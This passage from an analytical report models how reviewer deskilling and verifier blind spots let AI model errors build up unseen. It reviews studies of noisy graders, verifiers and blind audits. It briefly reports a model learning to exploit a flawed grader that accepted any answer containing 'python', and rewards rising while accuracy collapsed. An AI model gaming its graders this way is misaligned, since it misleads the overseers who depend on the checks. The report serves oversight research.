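where η is the learning rate, σ is the spread of the grades, and *J* is the share of right answers that the grader approves minus the share of wrong answers that it approves. Errors die out if *J* is positive, take over if it is negative and stay where they are if it is zero. In experiments with a small language model that wrote Python programs, the researchers corrupted the grades by varying amounts, and accuracy improved or declined according to the sign of *J*.

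For a reviewer who rejects a share *f* of right answers, *J* is s − f. The critical skill is therefore *f*, so the reviewer only has to reject wrong answers more often than right ones. If passed errors also earn a surplus, the critical skill becomes (m + kf)/(m + k). This is 0.29 with the numbers above and reviewers who reject 5 per cent of right answers.

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise in the grades changes the speed of learning but not its result, as long as *J* is positive. At a *J* of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as long. In their model, however, errors never return once training has removed them. If new errors keep arriving, slower correction leads to a higher steady error rate, by an amount that depends on the training method. In the simple balance, halving skill from 0.8 to 0.4 nearly doubles the error rate, from 12 to 22 per cent. Now suppose Rad and colleagues' equation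 includes a small inflow of errors and the grader sometimes rejects right answers. Halving *J* then raises a low error rate by only about 40 per cent, because their method corrects frequent errors more efficiently than rare ones.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

Two teams with the same average skill can produce models with very different error rates. Suppose the new errors fall into five equally common kinds and *g* is 9. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of each kind, the steady error rate is 12 per cent, as before. If they catch 97.5 per cent of four kinds and 10 per cent of the fifth, their average is still 80 per cent, but the error rate settles at 24 per cent. The fifth kind accounts for 17 of the 24 percentage points.

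When reviewers make random mistakes, one may miss a fault that another catches. The verdicts on that kind of fault are mixed but mostly negative, so training still reduces it, but more slowly. Random mistakes therefore only partly average out. When all the reviewers miss the same kind of fault, almost all the verdicts on it are positive, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

Most of the evidence comes from automatic graders. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of them and concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one of these studies, the experimenters reversed the grades on 40 per cent of the questions. A model that started at 5 per cent on a mathematics test still reached 72 per cent, compared with 76 per cent when the grades were correct. Other models are less robust, and one of similar size collapsed when the experimenters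 reversed 30 per cent of the grades, even though *J* was 0.4 and Rad and colleagues' equation predicts only slower learning.

Grader errors do more damage when a model can learn to trigger them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested graders that consistently made the same mistake on arithmetic tasks. When the grader accepted any answer that contained the word "python", the share of correct answers ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct grader. When the mistake occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. If this carries over to human reviewers, a blind spot that only half the team shares may do limited harm, but the experiment used simple tasks and an artificial flaw.

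Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment that more closely resembles the case of a deskilled team. The experimenters replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. A reviewer who accepts the AI's answers without working through them would introduce the same kind of error. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A method for correcting noisy grades failed even when the researchers gave it the true error rates, because it assumes that mistakes do not depend on the question. Checking the references again was the only remedy that worked. The decline was gradual, but each figure comes from one round of training, not a loop in which the weakened model supplies the next set of references.

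### Retraining on assisted decisions

In a company that uses AI for medical diagnosis, doctors see the model's suggestion before they decide, and their decisions then train the next model. To analyse this kind of retraining, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, plot the quality of the decisions people make with a model's help against the quality of the model alone. If the company can train a new model that exactly reproduces the assisted decisions, the new model's quality equals the height of this curve at the old model's quality. Quality therefore improves from one model to the next where the curve lies above the diagonal, because people improve on the model, and declines where it lies below, because people do worse than the model.

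Quality stops changing where the curve meets the diagonal. A continuous curve must meet it at least once and may meet it several times, so two companies that start with different models can end up at different levels of quality. Sühr and colleagues call all of these points stable. In the lake model's terms, a crossing where the curve is steeper than the diagonal is a tipping threshold, because a slightly better model leads to further improvement and a slightly worse one to further decline. The company can't tell where it is on the curve, since it judges each new model by how well it matches the same human decisions.

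To estimate such a curve, the researchers needed a task with a known best answer, so they chose the knapsack problem, in which a person packs items to get the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each participant had three minutes for each of ten problems with 18 items. The score was the value of the packed items as a percentage of the best possible value. The researchers analysed data from 1,289 of the 1,408 people who completed the study, excluding those who had reloaded the page or used the back button. Some participants worked alone, and others saw recommendations from one of six models with average scores from 72 to 92 per cent.

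People in the comparable group without recommendations scored 90.9 per cent. People assisted by the worst model scored 89.4 per cent, which was not significantly lower, and those assisted by the best model scored 92.6 per cent. So a company that started with the worst model could reach 89 per cent in one round of retraining, if the retrained model copied the assisted decisions perfectly. Within the tested range, assisted people's scores roughly matched the model's only near 92 per cent, where their improvement on it was half a point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Bonuses of up to 20 pence per percentage point did not improve the results of people who worked alone.

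The data contain no sign of a tipping threshold. A second stable level would require people's scores to rise faster than the model's over some range, but people's assisted scores rose by about 3 points while the models' scores rose by 20. This task favoured stability, however, because people were good at it without help and didn't have time to lose that ability during ten problems. Sühr and colleagues also trained all six models on optimal solutions, to avoid running one experiment after another. They never ran the loop, and they warn that models trained on human decisions would probably develop differently.

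Their results also imply that a fixed *s* in the error balance is optimistic, because the same reviewers may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as the model improves. People closed about three fifths of the gap between the model's score and the best possible score when they had the worst model, but only about 6 per cent when they had the best. The participants came from the same pool and were no less skilled, but a good model leaves only the mistakes that people find hard to correct. Sometimes they even submitted worse solutions than the model recommended, although the screen displayed the value of both.

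Later work mostly studies questions related to this result. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, reviewed 84 works on predictions that change the data used to train later models. For example, a bank that uses a model to decide on loans learns about repayment only from the applicants it approved. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* includes a variant in which the AI's performance depends on human skill, and the main model's two outcomes persist. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* leaves the effect of adoption on future AI output as an extension.

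### Human cognition, data quality and model capability

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, do attempt to join both halves. They follow human cognition *H*, the quality *Q* of the data that people and AI produce together, and model capability *M*. With *r* for reliance and the constants regrouped, their equations are

dH/dt = A(1 − r) − BrH + I₁

dQ/dt = CH − DrM + I₂

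dM/dt = PQ − FrM + I₃

The constants *A* to *F* and *P* are positive, and I₁, I₂ and I₃ are outside inputs such as education, data curation and technical innovation. People gain ability by working without AI and lose it by relying on AI. Human ability improves the data, AI-generated content degrades them, and good data improve the model.

Wu and colleagues claim that the system undergoes a transcritical bifurcation as reliance increases. Below a critical reliance, they say, a state of high capability is stable, and above it the system converges to a degenerate one. This does not follow from the equations. Reliance is a fixed parameter, and *H*, *Q* and *M* appear only on their own, multiplied by constants, never squared or multiplied by each other. The system is therefore linear. Setting the rates to zero gives exactly one steady state for each positive *r*:

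H = [A(1 − r) + I₁] / (Br)

M = (CH + I₂) / (Dr)

Q = (FrM − I₃) / P

A transcritical bifurcation needs two steady states, and here there is only one.

That steady state is also always stable. Cognition returns to its steady value at the rate *Br*, whatever the data and the model do. For the other two variables, the rates λ at which a small disturbance grows or shrinks satisfy

λ² + Frλ + PDr = 0

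Both coefficients are positive when *r* is positive, so every solution has a negative real part and the disturbance dies out, sometimes after a few oscillations. There is no critical level of reliance between 0 and 1.

With every constant at 1 and no outside inputs, the steady value of *H* is 4 at a reliance of 0.2, 1 at 0.5 and 0.25 at 0.8. The three regimes in the paper's simulations (growth, equilibrium and degeneration) can all come from a single steady state of this kind. When reliance is low, the steady values are high and the system approaches them slowly, so a short run looks like unlimited growth. When reliance is high, the same starting point lies above the steady values and every variable declines.

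Wu and colleagues locate the critical reliance where steady-state data quality changes most steeply, much as *The enrichment paradox* located its threshold of 0.85. In the printed equations, steady-state quality changes in proportion to 1/r, so it always falls most steeply at the lowest plotted reliance. A threshold in the middle of the range presumably comes from something else, such as the limited length of the simulations.

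The equations leave out the model's effect on people. The paper's diagram has an arrow from *M* to *H*, but neither *M* nor *Q* appears in the equation for *H*. If reliance rose with the model's capability, as it does in the delegation model, the equations would contain products of variables, and several steady states would at least be possible. Wu and colleagues describe their model as conceptual and don't claim to have validated it. It is best read as a list of plausible effects, not as evidence for a threshold.

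### When automatic checks replace reviewers

The analysis above treats reviewers' verdicts as central to training, but for many models they no longer are. Gupta and Joshi describe how most open reasoning models are now based on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares an answer with a key or runs code against tests. Other developers use AI judges. If training uses no reviewer verdicts, *s* drops out of the correction term, although a deskilled team still lets errors through to customers.

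Some products, such as Cursor, still learn from their users. Cursor calls its approach unusual because it releases new models throughout the day, but the practice has spread. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train models on data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's GitHub is going to start using Copilot interactions to train AI* (2026), these data include the outputs that a user has "accepted or modified". GitHub excludes Copilot's business and enterprise customers, so the training data include verdicts from hobbyists and freelancers but not from many of the professional review teams whose skill is at issue.

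Most systems probably lie between the extremes. Let *w* be the independent signal share, the share of model errors that tests, audits or outcomes reveal without the reviewers. If the reviewers then catch a share *s* of the rest, training receives a signal about w + (1 − w)s of the errors, which replaces *s* in the balance. With *g* = 9 and no independent signal, a fall in skill from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the model's error rate from 12 to 36 per cent. If automatic checks find half of the errors, the same fall raises it only from 11 to 16 per cent. At the values of *k* and *m* used above, the critical skill for runaway reinforcement disappears once the checks find more than a quarter of the errors. So even checks that aren't very good can greatly weaken the link between reviewer skill and model error, provided that they don't miss the same errors as the reviewers.

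Review quality varies with the type of check. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes AI judges as prone to accept wrong solutions and rule-based checkers as prone to reject right ones. On one set of mathematics problems that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an AI judge rejected 16.2 per cent of the right answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of the wrong ones. Both have a *J* well above zero, about 0.9 for the checker and 0.5 for the judge. In another study they review, however, training with AI judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate made the model worse, and only judges that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it.

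For code, weak tests seem to do less harm than one might fear. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that training with tests that accepted some faulty programs did not amplify the faults. The share of wrong programs that passed the tests drifted down in one of three comparisons and stayed flat in the other two, even when the researchers doubled the length of training. In the balance above, this corresponds to a small *m*. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, so the tests were not removing those bugs either.

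Automatic checkers can also miss more of a model's errors as the model improves, even if the checkers get no worse. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers one AI verifier rejected fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the model writing the answers became stronger. The verifier had no reference answers and was tested outside training. The knapsack study found a similar pattern in people, who corrected less and less as the recommendations improved, although they themselves had not changed.

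Answer keys and tests also depend on human judgement. Gupta and Joshi cite audits that found errors in 11 per cent of the reference solutions for HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, and in about a fifth of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgements on the steps of mathematical solutions. Developers can avoid reference answers by rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most frequent answer, but this is unstable at scale. In one run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within some 260 training steps, while the rewards kept rising. In another study, correct labels for 20 per cent of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

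Automation may therefore shift the dependence on human skill rather than end it. Fewer people need to judge outputs, but each judgement affects more of the training. If these people write answer keys and tests from scratch, they get the practice that reviewers lose, and the feedback loop between skill and model error is weak. If they instead approve keys that an AI drafts, the loop returns within this smaller group.

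The training studies behind these findings are a narrow sample. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, few use a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. For AI agents that carry out long series of actions, which is the hardest work for a reviewer to follow, they found audits of the checkers but no training studies.

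## Why the number of errors caught can mislead

A company that retrains its assistant on reviewers' verdicts will probably judge the assistant by those verdicts too. Rejections are easy to count, but the number of errors caught, *o* = *s* × *e*, falls both when the model makes fewer errors and when reviewers miss more of them.

### Fewer caught errors from a worse model

When the model trains on the verdicts, skill affects the count twice, because it determines both how many errors reviewers notice and how many the model goes on making. Putting the steady error rate from the simple balance, *e* = 1/(1 + *gs*), into the formula for caught errors gives

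o = s / (1 + gs)

As skill falls, true error rises and caught errors fall. The figures below are percentages of all outputs, with *g* = 9.

| Reviewer skill | True error | Caught errors | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 18.2 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.2 | 35.7 | 7.1 | 28.6 |
| 0.1 | 52.6 | 5.3 | 47.4 |

When reviewer skill drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the model's error rate almost triples and the number of missed errors increases twelvefold, but the number of errors caught falls by about a quarter.

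The count moves so little because corrections must keep pace with new errors in a steady state, so *ko* = *u*(1 − *e*), or *o* = (1 − *e*)/*g*. Caught errors are like the water draining from a bath that stays at a constant level. The bath drains as fast as it fills whether it is nearly empty or nearly full, so measuring the flow through the drain won't reveal the level.

A company that knew *g* could calculate the true error rate from the share of outputs in which reviewers catch errors, since *e* = 1 − *go*. But the result is very sensitive to *g*. If reviewers catch errors in 9 per cent of outputs, the true error rate is 28 per cent when *g* is 8, 19 per cent when it is 9 and 10 per cent when it is 10.

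The number of errors caught doesn't always fall as reviewers lose skill. If training also reinforces the errors that reviewers miss, with the same illustrative rates as before (*u* = 0.06, *k* = 0.54 and *m* = 0.18 a month), reviewers catch errors in 10 per cent of outputs at a skill of 0.8, 12 per cent at 0.25 and 8 per cent at 0.1. A manager watching the count would see it rise slightly and then fall, while the true error rate rose from 13 to 48 to 77 per cent.

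The timing of changes in the count can also mislead. Suppose experienced reviewers leave and their replacements have a skill of 0.5 instead of 0.8. In the simple balance, caught errors drop at once from 9.8 to 6.1 per cent, because the new team misses more and the model hasn't changed yet. The model's errors then build up, and over the next six months the count climbs most of the way to 9.1 per cent. The model gets worse throughout this period, but the count alone would suggest a sudden improvement followed by a partial relapse.

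### Errors that surface without the reviewers

Crashes, complaints and audits bring a share *w* of errors to light anyway (the independent signal share). If this happens independently of review, the errors the company knows about are

o = e(w + (1 − w)s)

Suppose that the independent reports end up in an incident log and never reach training. The model's error rate is then still 1/(1 + *gs*), so

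o = (w + (1 − w)s) / (1 + gs)

The slope of this expression with respect to *s* has the same sign as 1 − *w*(1 + *g*). Known errors therefore rise with skill only while

w < 1 / (1 + g)

which is 0.10 for *g* = 9. Above that value, worse review makes the signal louder. The table shows known errors in per cent of outputs, again with *g* = 9.

| Reviewer skill | *w* = 0.05 | *w* = 0.10 | *w* = 0.30 |
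|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| 0.2 | 8.6 | 10.0 | 15.7 |

At exactly 0.10, the total is the same at every level of skill. At 0.30, it moves in the right direction but understates the problem, rising by half while true error almost triples. The threshold falls as *g* rises, from 0.20 at *g* = 4 to 0.01 at *g* = 99, because stronger correction makes the error rate depend more on the reviewers and rise more steeply when they get worse.

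The condition changes if training uses the independent reports. If all of them reach training, known errors always rise with skill, so a deskilled team again produces a reassuring count. Suppose that the part that reaches training is w′. Worse review then makes the signal louder only if

w − w′ > (1 − w) / g

With *w* = 0.3 and *g* = 9, training has to leave out about a quarter of the reports. Leaving them out is a bad way to get an alarm, though. At a skill of 0.2, using all of them brings the model's error rate down from 36 to 20 per cent. (A louder signal also gives reviewers a reason to rely less on the model, which affects whether the whole loop tips.)

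Counting the errors caught in review separately from those that surface later gives a better warning. With *w* = 0.10, known errors are 10 per cent of outputs at any skill. At a skill of 0.8, reviewers catch 9.8 points of that and 0.2 surface later, while at 0.2 the split is 7.1 and 2.9. The ratio of late errors to those caught in review is *w*(1 − *s*)/*s*, which does not depend on the model's error rate and rises sixteenfold as skill falls from 0.8 to 0.2. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether each defect came to light during review, after review but before production, or after production, which would allow this comparison. It rates the feasibility as low to moderate, partly because people and AI systems often write an output together. The ratio also rises if customers become better at spotting faults, so it is informative only while *w* stays roughly constant.

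Rejections also overstate the number of errors caught, because reviewers reject some correct outputs. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts checked an AI system that rates teaching videos. They disagreed with 44 per cent of the errors that the researchers had planted and with 10 per cent of the correct outputs. At those rates, reviewers checking 100 outputs, 12 of them wrong, would reject about 5 wrong outputs and 9 correct ones. Doubling the number of wrong outputs would raise total rejections by only about 30 per cent.

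The count also depends on how much work it takes to report an error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, and others also had to supply the right one. The second group reported fewer errors. It accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly differed. A company that starts requiring reviewers to explain their corrections may therefore record fewer errors even if its model has not improved.

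### A checker that saw 3 per cent

Measuring the gap between caught and true errors requires a reliable answer key that the reviewer can't see. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, set this up with AI models in place of people. A cheap model answered mathematics questions, and a second model, the verifier, judged each solution. When the verifier rejected a solution, a stronger model wrote a replacement, and the cheap model then trained on the replacements. Companies use the same arrangement without the training, called a cascade, to save money. The verifier saw the question and the worked solution, but only the researchers had the answers, which they used for measurement and never for training.

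In the main run, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered school-level word problems and GPT-4o mini checked its work. By GPT-4o mini's judgments, about 3 per cent of the delivered answers were wrong in every round, but the true figure ranged from 14 to 32 per cent. A copy of the Qwen model that received no training stayed near 13 per cent.

Training caused this decline, not the verifier's blind spot. After enough training, the cheap model could no longer produce answers in the right format, apparently because the examples came only from the hardest questions and another model had written them in a different style. The experiment is therefore evidence about how errors are measured. The verifier had already accepted most of the delivered answers, so it was bound to find few errors when it judged them again, whatever had gone wrong with the model.

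A separate test, with no training involved, is closer to the problem of human review. The researchers kept GPT-4o mini as the verifier and varied the size of the model it was checking. It accepted 12 per cent of the wrong answers from the smallest model, which had half a billion parameters, and 55 per cent of those from a model with 14 billion, so its *s* fell from 0.88 to 0.45. The three largest models were too close together to rank. Rajput and colleagues attribute the fall to more capable models making subtler mistakes, which would also fit the knapsack results. If a model's true error rate halved from 40 to 20 per cent while *s* fell by this much, caught errors would drop from 35 to 9 per cent of answers, making the improvement look fourfold.

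On harder problems, using GPT-4.1, a stronger verifier than GPT-4o mini, cut the share of wrong answers that passed from 42 per cent to about 5 per cent. But GPT-4.1 also rejected some correct answers. It rejected 46 per cent of all answers when only 39 per cent were wrong, so its rejection rate overstated the error rate.

Rajput and colleagues also propose that training on the verifier's rejections can't lower the error rate below a certain floor. Training removes the errors that the verifier catches and gets no direct signal about the rest. If a model starts out wrong on 20 per cent of questions and the verifier misses 40 per cent of those errors, about 8 per cent of the delivered answers should stay wrong however long training continues. General improvement may fix some of the missed errors too, so 8 per cent is an upper estimate.

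The researchers could test the floor only in a simulation, because none of their training runs improved a real model. In the simulated classification task, the formula gave a floor of 33 per cent and the error rate settled at 25 per cent, while the verifier reported 4.6 per cent. With a perfect verifier, delivered errors fell to zero. They concede that some of this follows almost automatically from how they built the simulation. The argument also leaves out new errors. In a model where new errors keep arriving, any kind that nobody catches accumulates, and the 8 per cent would be only the starting level.

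The rest of the evidence has limits too. Each training result comes from a single run, so the exact path from 14 to 32 per cent may not repeat, though a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The cheap models were small, and the questions had one right answer. All three authors work for one company, AltSlate Labs, although they have published their code and data. No human reviewed anything. Unlike GPT-4o mini, people can ask a colleague or notice that a customer is unhappy, and they can also get worse with time.

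### Tests and people that share the model's mistakes

The usual safeguard is to test the model on examples it never trained on. This fails if the same people, with the same blind spots, labelled both sets. Cook and Klawa (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, deliberately introduced labelling errors into training data. When they put the same errors into the validation data, the models appeared to perform well even with a quarter of the labels wrong. They give few details of the experiment, but an example shows how this can happen. If reviewers mislabel a quarter of cases by a consistent rule, a model that learns the rule perfectly will score 100 per cent on their test but be right in only 75 per cent of cases. A model that labelled every case correctly would score 75 per cent on the test. Random labelling mistakes would lower a model's score instead of inflating it.

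Reviewers can also take on the model's mistakes while checking its work. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies of people judging AI answers in law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people discussed four two-choice questions with a chatbot. On average, the probability they gave to the AI's original answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. Their final answers were right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if they had simply accepted the AI's answers.

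The second study was closer to careful review. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to judge 48 answers each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question, and told them that the AI was usually but not always right. People were more confident in the AI's answer after the research than before it, even when the answer was wrong, and so were the participants who earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Giving some participants an AI-written list of points to check did not help. Those with and without the list scored about the same as the AI alone.

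The researchers' explanation is confirmation bias, where people find support for one of the AI's claims and take it as support for the conclusion. This is plausible, but a wrong answer to a hard question may also have so much easily found evidence on its side that a novice cannot see through it, and then an unbiased novice would become more confident too. The research still helped somewhat, since people moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong. Ten others who never saw the AI's answers scored 73 per cent, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main study. The researchers did not assign this group at random, and it is very small, so the result is only a hint that seeing the answer first pulls good reviewers towards the AI's level.

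A low count of errors can also make people check less. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models workers who decide how long to check a draft based on how often they believe the AI errs. In one example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten minutes to fix it and ten hours to deal with one that slips through. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI errs in more than 0.85 per cent of drafts. Above that threshold, workers who know the AI's true error rate let errors through in 0.85 per cent of drafts, however high that rate is.

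Suppose a worker assumes that the AI's error rate is the rate at which they caught errors last time. If the AI errs in 10 per cent of drafts, the worker's estimate settles at about 9 per cent, close to the true rate. If it errs in 2 per cent, the worker catches errors in 1.15 per cent of drafts, takes that as the error rate, checks less and then catches errors in only 0.52 per cent. That is below the break-even rate, so the worker stops checking and all the errors get through. In this example, the worker stops checking whenever the true rate is below about 3.4 per cent, even with no loss of skill.

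Lijo's own experiment used AI reviewers to check drafts containing nine figures from company filings. Reviewers that received the true error rate let no wrong figures through. Those that received a rate ten times too low checked seven fewer figures, and 22.5 per cent of their briefs contained a wrong figure. People may not react as sharply.

### Seeded errors, blind second review and outcome audits

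Seeded errors are mistakes planted to test reviewers. The share that reviewers find measures *s* directly, and dividing the rate of caught errors by *s* gives an estimate of the true error rate. If a team catches errors in 7.1 per cent of outputs and finds a fifth of the seeded ones, the model's estimated error rate is about 36 per cent.

This works only if seeded errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the seeds are easier and the team finds half of them, the same calculation gives 14 per cent. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers corrected 82 per cent of the figures with a spelling mistake or a confused digit, 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong cell of the table and 31 per cent of those that broke a rule about what to count. A tester could therefore greatly change the measured skill by choosing a different mix of errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes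 a test with 100 errors planted in psychology papers, which had to include deleted passages as well as inserted mistakes because a missing explanation is harder to notice than a false statement. Gan and Gan point out that seeding measures detection only of the kinds of error that someone thought to seed.

The results also go out of date when the model changes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) reports that people's ability to spot false matches varied significantly between face recognition algorithms, even when their error rates were comparable. A team's score on last year's seeds may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it catches the current model's errors.

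*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws across all of AI agents' activity and measuring the share that neither the automatic monitors nor the human reviewers catch. This fills a gap in ordinary seeding, which tests reviewers only on work that reaches them.

In a blind second review, someone who has seen neither the first verdict nor, ideally, the AI's answer checks a sample of cases. This can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. The sample has to include outputs that the first reviewers approved, because rechecking only the rejected ones measures false alarms but not misses. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tests an AI checker on published AI papers. The researchers could read the 316 mistakes it flagged to measure how many were real, but they had to plant 90 mistakes to measure how many it missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports a blind reading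 of 650 records labelled by an AI model, which found 73 misses and 14 false positives. The misses accounted for an estimated 91 per cent of the resulting bias, so the recommended next step was to sample more of the records that the model had not flagged.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) makes a similar case with a simulation of checks on US food assistance payments. When the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could recognise and people reviewed only those flags, 21 jurisdictions reached their target. Adding ordinary review, which also finds errors in unflagged cases, raised the number to 27.

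A second reviewer from the same team may share its blind spots, and Beck and colleagues point out that agreement can overstate quality when every reviewer has seen the same AI suggestion. Blind review is also a slow way to show that errors are rare. By the standard formula that Lijo uses, being 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3 per cent requires about 100 clean cases in a row, and getting below 0.85 per cent requires 352. Finding a serious problem takes much less reviewing. In Rajput and colleagues' main run, a sample of 100 delivered answers would have contained about 14 wrong ones at best, compared with the 3 implied by the verifier's figure. Using the reviews to repair the model is harder. In their simulation, auditing 40 per cent of all items and training on the results cut the remaining error only from 25 to 22 per cent, because the verifier already judged most of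 the audited items well.

Outcome audits check what happened after approval, such as whether the software crashed, the patient recovered or the customer came back. They can reveal an error that every reviewer would have passed, which neither of the other methods can do reliably. But they miss errors that cause no visible harm, and they usually can't show whether a rejected output would have been fine, because nobody used it. Conspicuous failures are more likely to be noticed than quiet ones, so the errors these audits find are not a representative sample of those that reviewers miss. Outcomes also arrive late. If a fault takes six months to cause trouble, a model on Cursor's five-hour cycle could have gone through more than 800 rounds of training by the time anyone traces the fault to a bad approval.

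## A worked model of the full loop and its thresholds

The delegation and adoption models hold the AI's quality fixed while people's skill changes, and the error balance holds people's skill fixed while the AI's quality changes. A model of the full loop needs three links: from reliance to skill, from the errors reviewers notice to their reliance, and from those errors to the next version of the AI. Several published models have rough versions of all three, but none has the AI learn from reviewers' verdicts on its outputs.

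### The closest published models

Meng's *Cognitive Debt* (2026) comes nearest to modeling the full loop. Workers gain unaided ability by working alone and lose it otherwise. Each period without a visible AI failure lowers their estimate of the risk, so they hand over more work. The AI's quality falls as they hand over more, and falls further as the stock of work they could not have checked grows relative to their remaining ability. But Meng assumes this formula for quality instead of deriving it from the errors workers catch. Quality also depends only on the previous period's reliance and ability, so uncorrected errors do not build up from one version of the AI to the next.

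*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) models five quantities: the size and quality of an online archive, the AI's skill, people's skill and the number of questions people ask the AI. In the model, more skilled people ask fewer questions. Human feedback improves the AI more when people ask more questions, whether or not those giving the feedback can tell good answers from bad ones.

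Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, studies chains of language models that learn partly from fresh human writing and partly from their predecessors' output. When people can ask the model instead of finding things out themselves, the effort of finding out exactly determines how reliable the model ends up, and someone must keep making that effort. Le also describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which relying on an AI can erode people's ability to learn. People can override a failed AI answer by learning for themselves, but the AI updates only on the population's average, not on people's judgments of its answers.

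The model in the rest of this section is an illustration made for this report. Nobody has fitted it to data, and its parameter values are round numbers. It can show which assumptions lead to a tipping threshold, but not where the threshold lies for a real team.

### The equations and their steady states

The full system is

ds/dt = α(1 − r)(1 − s) − βrs

1 − r = o² / (o² + h²)

de/dt = u(1 − e) − kse

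o = se

The skill equation has the same form as Krakauer's, with a ceiling of 1, a practice rate of α and a decay rate of β. The last two equations are the simple error balance and the formula for caught errors.

The second equation is the new link. The half-checking level *h* is the rate of caught errors at which reviewers work through half the cases themselves. At half that rate they work through a fifth of the cases, and at twice that rate, four fifths. Reliance adjusts immediately, while skill and model error take months to change.

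At a steady state, model error is 1/(1 + gs) and caught errors are s/(1 + gs), as before. Skill holds steady when practice balances decay, so α(1 − r)(1 − s) = βrs. The reliance formula implies that (1 − r)/r = o²/h², which turns the balance into

o²(1 − s) = Ls, where L = βh²/α

Substituting for *o* gives s²(1 − s) = Ls(1 + gs)². One solution is *s* = 0. Any other steady state must satisfy

s(1 − s) = L(1 + gs)²

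The number *L* combines everything the model includes about the reviewers. It is small if they lose skill slowly, regain it quickly and start working through cases after seeing only a few errors.

Dividing both sides by (1 + gs)² leaves *L* alone on the right. The left side, s(1 − s)/(1 + gs)², is zero at no skill and at full skill, and it has a single peak in between, at s = 1/(2 + g), where its value is 1/(4(1 + g)). So there are two non-zero steady states if

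L < 1 / (4(1 + g))

The two nonzero states merge in a fold at s = 1/(2 + g) when the two sides are equal, and above that value only zero skill remains. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model of people's capacity to adapt. That model has stable states at zero and at a high level, with an unstable "minimum viable capability" between them, and the high and unstable states merge at a critical level of AI use.

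Zero skill is stable for every choice of parameters. When skill is very low, decay is proportional to *s*, while practice is proportional to *s*², because reviewers practise only in response to errors they catch. Suppose a team with a skill of 0.01 and an *h* of 0.2 reviews a model that is wrong 92 per cent of the time. The team catches errors in 0.9 per cent of outputs and works through about one case in 500, which is far too little practice to maintain even that skill. The people Le describes keep learning because an unreliable model gives them a reason to find things out. Reviewers here have that reason only if they can tell that the model is unreliable.

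### A numerical example

Let α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 a month. A reviewer who does all the work alone closes half the gap to full skill in about three and a half months, and one who accepts everything loses half their skill in about seven months. With *u* = 0.06 and *k* = 0.54 a month as before, *g* is 9. *L* is h²/2, and the fold is at *h* = 0.224.

| *h* | Skill | Reliance | True error (%) | Caught errors (%) | Skill at the unstable state |
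|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 11 | 9.9 | 0.001 |
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 15 | 9.5 | 0.006 |
| 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 22 | 8.7 | 0.015 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 35 | 7.2 | 0.037 |
| 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 47 | 5.9 | 0.065 |

Even perfect reviewers would catch errors in only 10 per cent of outputs, so a team that does half the work itself when it catches errors at that rate can never settle at a reliance below one half. A team that needs to see errors in 20 per cent of outputs before it does half the work ends up with a skill of 0.21.

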